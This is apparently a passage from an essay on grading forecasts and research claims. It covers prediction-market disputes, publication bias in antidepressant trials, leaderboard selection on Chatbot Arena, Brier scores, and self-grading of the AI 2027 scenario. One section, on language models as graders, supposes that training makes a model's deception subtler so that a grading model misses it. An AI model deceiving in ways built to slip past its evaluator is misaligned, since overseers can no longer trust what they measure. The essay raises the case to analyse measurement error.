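Prediction markets give people a financial reason to challenge mistakes. On Polymarket in early 2025, someone would propose a verdict and put up a deposit. If nobody objected within a couple of hours, the verdict stood. Anyone who disagreed could object by putting up their own deposit. Repeated disputes went to a vote among holders of a particular digital token, weighted by how many tokens each held.

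That procedure can fail badly. In March 2025, token holders settled a market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. They voted yes, although the two governments hadn't signed a deal. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations but refused refunds. Token holders could vote on markets they had bet on, so the people settling a dispute could have more at stake than the original forecaster.

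#### Language models as graders

Language models can grade thousands of answers cheaply, and they are easy to blind by removing names and dates. They can also be accurate, as Ying and colleagues found when using them to check trial registrations. But as with unblinded doctors, overall accuracy matters less than whether the errors are mostly in the same direction.

Return to the developer whose models gave 100 deceptive answers to 500 questions before training and 60 afterwards, a reduction of 40%. Suppose training makes the remaining deception subtler, so that her grading model overlooks 5 of the first 100 deceptive answers but 12 of the later 60. It makes only 17 mistakes in 1,000 answers, so it is more than 98% accurate. She would nevertheless measure:

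reduction = 1 − (48 ÷ 95) ≈ 49%

A few errors by the grader have brought the researcher's result within a percentage point of her 50% success criterion. Blinding the grader to which model produced each output wouldn't help, because it could still miss subtle deception.

A small check by hand probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. Among the answers that the grader passed, about 1% of the earlier ones and 3% of the later ones are deceptive. If the developer read a random 100 from each group, she would expect to find one mistake in the first and two or three in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She would do better to have all 857 passed answers read by someone who doesn't know which model wrote each one. At two minutes each, that would take about 29 hours.

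## Counting every claim and combining the verdicts

A grader can only judge the claims she receives. If a developer holds back the bad ones, the overall score will be wrong even if every verdict is right. The denominator of a hit rate must therefore count every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones. Medicine has good evidence of what happens when attempts are left out, because for some drugs an outsider holds the full list of trials.

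### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plans before the trials start, so a company can't hide a trial from it or switch the outcome the trial was meant to measure. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals.

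| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article made the trial look positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. If the 51 articles had all agreed with the FDA, 37 (73%) would have been positive. Missing trials therefore explain about half of the gap between 51% and 94%, and misleading articles explain the other half. Even an honest grader working from the journals could have corrected only for the misleading articles.

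The drugs also looked 32% more effective than they were overall, and between 11% and 69% more effective individually. The comparison can't show who was responsible, since companies may not have submitted the missing trials or journals may have rejected them.

The same group later checked whether reporting had improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, journals reported seven (47%) accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs. Journal articles had overstated the older drugs' advantage over placebo by 0.10 standard deviations (0.41 instead of 0.31) and overstated the newer drugs' advantage by 0.05 (0.29 instead of 0.24).

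Companies varied widely around that average. Journals accurately reported every trial of the two newest drugs. The FDA had seven trials of a third drug, vilazodone, two of which were positive. Journals published only those two, so the drug's public record was two successes in two trials instead of two in seven.

Two negative trials of the fourth drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only as a single positive article, which pooled their data and used a method other than the primary one to account for patients who had dropped out. When Turner and colleagues pooled the primary results instead, the difference from placebo was small and not significant (p = 0.27). A scorecard can hide failures the same way if it merges two missed forecasts into one broader forecast that came true.

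Turner's team thinks new rules on registering trials and reporting results probably explain much of the improvement. But antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials, and might have changed anyway.

#### Late results and missing ones

Publication bias also occurs outside antidepressant research. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* gathered research that tracked studies from approval onwards, including those never published. Most of this research found that studies with significant results were more likely to be published. In one Spanish hospital's cohort, researchers had published or were about to publish only 31% of closed trials.

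Negative results also tend to appear later. In a group of American HIV trials, most of the delay came after researchers had finished following their patients, so slower trials were not the main cause. Anyone who counts results soon after a burst of research will therefore find too high a share of successes. This problem affects AI most of the time, because a company can announce a success the same day and has no deadline for announcing a failure.

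US law requires many clinical trials to report their results, usually within one year of completion. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rule had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. The estimate is hard to compare with earlier ones because the agency didn't disclose which years it had examined (King & Spalding, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2026).

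Weak enforcement is a likely cause. Turner's team noted in 2022 that more than $5 billion in fines had built up and none had been collected. The FDA has gone beyond reminders in a few cases. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

Compliance seems better when the regulator has asked for a particular study, because a failure is harder to overlook when someone is waiting for that result. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research on studies that the FDA requested when approving drugs. Companies completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results.

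### Twenty-seven versions of one model

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows what can happen without them. Its users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models.

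Luck alone would then raise the published score. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and each rating has a standard error of about 8 points because the number of votes is limited. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about two standard errors, or 16 points, too high. Readers would need to know about the other 26 versions to allow for this.

The versions can also really differ. The Llama 4 version that reached second place was an experimental one, tuned to please voters. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and that they would update their policies.

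The operators also argued that private testing helps companies learn which version people prefer, which is a fair reason to allow it. A company could test as many versions as it liked if the leaderboard printed the number tested beside each score and rated the released version only on new votes. Lucky votes during testing would then not raise the released version's score, and readers could see how many versions the company had tried.

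### A registry that includes failures

Alignment research has the same gap, and one response would be a registry of experiments. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes that researchers submit plans in advance and that a linked journal guarantee to publish the results, including null ones. This would save others from repeating failed ideas. It might also help future AI systems predict how models behave, since they could read thousands of small studies.

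The proposal's author lists several difficulties and ends up doubting that the registry is a good idea.

- A failed experiment is informative only if the researcher was competent, so somebody has to review the work, and the people best able to do that may have better uses for their time.
- Writing up a failure is expensive, and a journal that few people respect offers little in return.
- Companies would keep some work private.
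- Some safety research could help people do harm. Leaving it out of an otherwise complete registry might show a novice where to look.

The author suggests cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up null results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

These objections to a journal are serious, but most are much weaker against a bare list. Readers need a competent write-up to learn why a method failed, but they need only nine dated lines, each with the claim, the criterion and the verdict, to learn that a developer tried nine methods and published one. The list would take minutes to fill in and wouldn't need reviewers. A company that can't reveal a plan could enter a hash of it instead.

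Without the public list, a forecaster could also post hashes of ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that comes true. The list would let readers see that there were ten entries and one reveal, and count the other nine as misses.

Dangerous research and researchers who never register would remain problems. But an AI developer's servers usually log every evaluation, so the company could let an outside auditor compare the log with the list without publishing either.

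### From verdicts to a single number

Each common method of summarising the completed list has a weakness that a forecaster can exploit, even unintentionally.

| Summary | How it works | What can flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Hits divided by all forecasts | Adding forecasts that were nearly certain |
| Average by category | Averages each topic, then averages the topics | Grouping the worst results into one topic |
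| Pace | Actual progress divided by predicted progress | Choosing the starting point or the curve |
| Brier score | Average squared error of the probabilities | Adding questions that were nearly certain |

A hit rate is the easiest to understand, although it depends heavily on whether partial hits earn half credit. It also treats a forecast made with 55% confidence the same as one made with 99%. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes confidence into account:

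Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1.

Three forecasts from a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, show how this works. Epoch AI, a research group, has analysed the survey's results. Respondents estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its official rating of the risk from its models in several areas during 2025. It did so in the three areas below.

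| Risk area | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 1 | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 1 | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 1 | 0.1225 |

The average is 0.7725 ÷ 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time. The forecasters did better by hit rate, since they were on the right side of 50% in two of the three cases. Three questions about one company's ratings are too few to judge anyone's skill, but they show that the same record can look decent or poor depending on how it is summarized.

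A forecaster gets her best expected Brier score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.30.

Counting every claim doesn't stop someone from choosing easy questions. If the survey had included seven more events that forecasters put at 99%, and all seven had happened, the score would have improved from 0.26 to 0.08 even though the forecasters had no more insight into AI risk.

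#### Baselines and fixed lists

One remedy is to compare her with a baseline forecaster who answers the same questions:

skill = 1 − (her Brier score ÷ the baseline's Brier score)

A positive result means that she beat the baseline. But the baseline must be confident on the easy questions too, or they will inflate her score. Against a baseline that assigns 50% to every question, the survey's skill on the three questions is −0.03, and adding the seven easy ones raises it to 0.69. If the baseline assigns 99% to the easy questions, as she does, her skill stays at −0.03. Market prices on the day of the forecast or a simple extrapolation of past trends would make a good baseline, provided that somebody chooses it before the results are in.

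The other remedy is a fixed list of questions written by someone else. All forecasters then answer the same mix of easy and hard questions, and none can drop the ones that went badly. A forecaster who skips a question can receive the baseline's score for it. Forecasters can be compared with one another this way, but their absolute scores still depend on how hard the questions were.

### How fast reality is following AI 2027

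The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might develop. In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded its predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that they measured pace instead of counting correct predictions. A pace of 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation roughly shows how this works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted that leading companies would reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value by October, taking about six months instead of two, or about a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of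 2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

#### Two ways to average

The headline figure of roughly 65% came from averaging within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

The difference comes largely from computing power. Seven of the 15 predictions were about it, and most of those were on pace. These seven make up 47% of a plain average but would make up 20% if there were five equally weighted categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average because they think computing power matters less for tracking progress than what AI systems can do with it, which people can measure directly.

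The choice has consequences, because the group uses the pace to revise its forecasts. In a later post, it converts one into the other with this formula:

new date = April 2025 + (time from April 2025 to the predicted date) ÷ pace

The scenario had AI fully automating coding at the start of 2027.

| Average used | Pace | Implied date for automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest | 58% | April 2028 |
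| Headline | 65% | December 2027 |
| By prediction, mean | 75% | August 2027 |
| By prediction, median | 84% | May 2027 |

Two reasonable ways of averaging the same 15 results can therefore move the date by up to 11 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the less flattering average in their headline and the more flattering one beside it, and explained why in a footnote, which is some evidence that they weren't trying to improve their record. But the scenario hadn't specified an averaging rule, so someone less scrupulous could have reported 84% from the same data. A sentence in April 2025 saying how to weight the categories would have removed the choice.

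#### One measure, two curves

The result for coding depends even more on which predicted curve is used for comparison. The scenario's forecast used METR's time horizon for coding tasks, at an 80% success rate. Progress ran at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the curve in the originally published graph, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times when measured against a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model at the speed of the scenario.

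Lifland and Kokotajlo published both numbers, and each is useful. Someone who wants to know whether the model described AI progress accurately should use 1.04, because the drawing error doesn't affect that. For grading the public forecast, 0.66 is the right number, because readers saw the faulty curve and could have acted on it. The scorecard should therefore show 0.66 as the verdict and 1.04 as a labelled correction.

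They had a similar problem with uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up a company's software research. After the scenario came out, METR published an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The group then lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what it had originally assumed for the start, so real progress during the year counted for little in the grade. The AI Futures Project says this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. Forecasting the change in uplift, with the starting value left open, would have separated the mistake about the starting level from the mistake about later progress.

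### Later grades and changing lists

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), had reached a more favorable verdict months earlier. It put progress about one month behind the scenario, finding that nearly every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. That is five months of predicted progress in six, or about 83% of the predicted pace. The review acknowledged that these early predictions were the easiest to verify. Unlike Kurzweil, whose outside graders were much harsher than he was, the AI 2027 team graded itself more harshly than this review did.

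By August 2026 the authors' own grade had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. AI progress may have sped up since February, but the list of predictions had also changed. According to the AI Futures Project, the authors had removed old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. They had also split uplift into two estimates, one for public models and one for internal ones, and left out a prediction about Chinese computing power for lack of data.

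Removing the benchmark predictions probably raised the average, because progress on SWE-bench had been unusually slow, while removing on-pace computing predictions probably lowered it. The net effect isn't obvious, so the February list should have been graded again alongside the new one to show readers how much of the rise came from AI progress and how much from changes to the list.

In the August grading, the authors also resisted a tempting change. Their worst miss was on public concern about AI, as measured by a particular survey. AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, but they left the miss in place. They also conceded a miss that no average would have captured. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and this apparently hadn't happened.

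In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about 1.9 times its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the rate to about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

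The same scenario was running at 65% of its predicted pace in February, at 70% to 90% in August, and five months ahead of schedule on one measure in November. These figures don't contradict one another, but they don't form a trend either, because the November figure covers only one company and one kind of progress, and rests on an estimate with wide error. The group treats the November measure as very important, and it may be, but a measure that becomes the main one after a striking result should be treated with the same caution as a secondary outcome that is promoted to primary.

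#### Compared with whom?

A pace of 65% looks better when compared with other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18. Todd said that he had underestimated progress too.

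If he is right, AI 2027 was wrong in an unusual direction, and perhaps by less than many forecasts that sounded more cautious. A pace compares a forecast only with reality, so it can't show how the forecast did relative to others. That comparison requires a baseline forecaster who answers the same questions at the same time.

### The AI Digest surveys

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 came close to that. It gave all 421 participants the same list of measures, the date to forecast for, and the current values. Half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they didn't represent the public or even AI researchers. The last column of the table, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, gives actual progress as a share of the progress that the median participant predicted.

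| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
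| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

Averaging the seven rows gives 116%, averaging by category (benchmarks, revenue, public opinion) gives 118%, and the median is 106%. Unlike with AI 2027, the averaging rule hardly matters. But an average near 100% would be misleading because two errors nearly cancel out. Revenue grew more than twice as much as people predicted, while public concern barely moved.

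The pace for revenue also depends on the shape of the expected curve. Revenue made 227% of the predicted rise in dollars but 152% in doublings, which suit a company that grows by a multiple each year. Part of the error came from the survey, which based its starting figure on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure for December was about $6.4 billion, and tripling that would still have given only about $19 billion.

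#### What a fixed list didn't fix

Writing the questions in advance kept anyone from dropping the revenue question, but it couldn't keep the measures from changing. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The starting score on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own test, and the final score came from Epoch AI, whose tests often give lower results. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, scored about 24% on OpenAI's test and at most 18.7% on Epoch AI's. The final RE-Bench score covered only five of its seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have beaten it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework, so the question about the persuasion rating had no answer.

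Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it.

| Measure | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

The seven figures average 77%. This looks excellent but is much weaker evidence than several hundred separate forecasts would be, because everyone was predicting the same seven outcomes. One more surprise like revenue would have lowered the average for all participants at once. Only about a third of participants gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

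Participants did best on benchmarks, where they had past scores to extrapolate, and worse on AI's effects in the world. A survey made up only of benchmarks would probably produce better scores but less useful information. The 2026 survey, which the AI Futures Project announced in January, kept revenue and public opinion alongside benchmarks and added uplift, which had been difficult to grade in AI 2027.

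Nobody can grade that survey until the year is over, nor the numbers that Lifland and Kokotajlo took from their scenario in February and promised to track. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in yearly revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026, and AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. At the scenario's speed, agents would by then complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already found progress slower than the scenario, so they were using these numbers as a basis for comparison, not as their own forecast.
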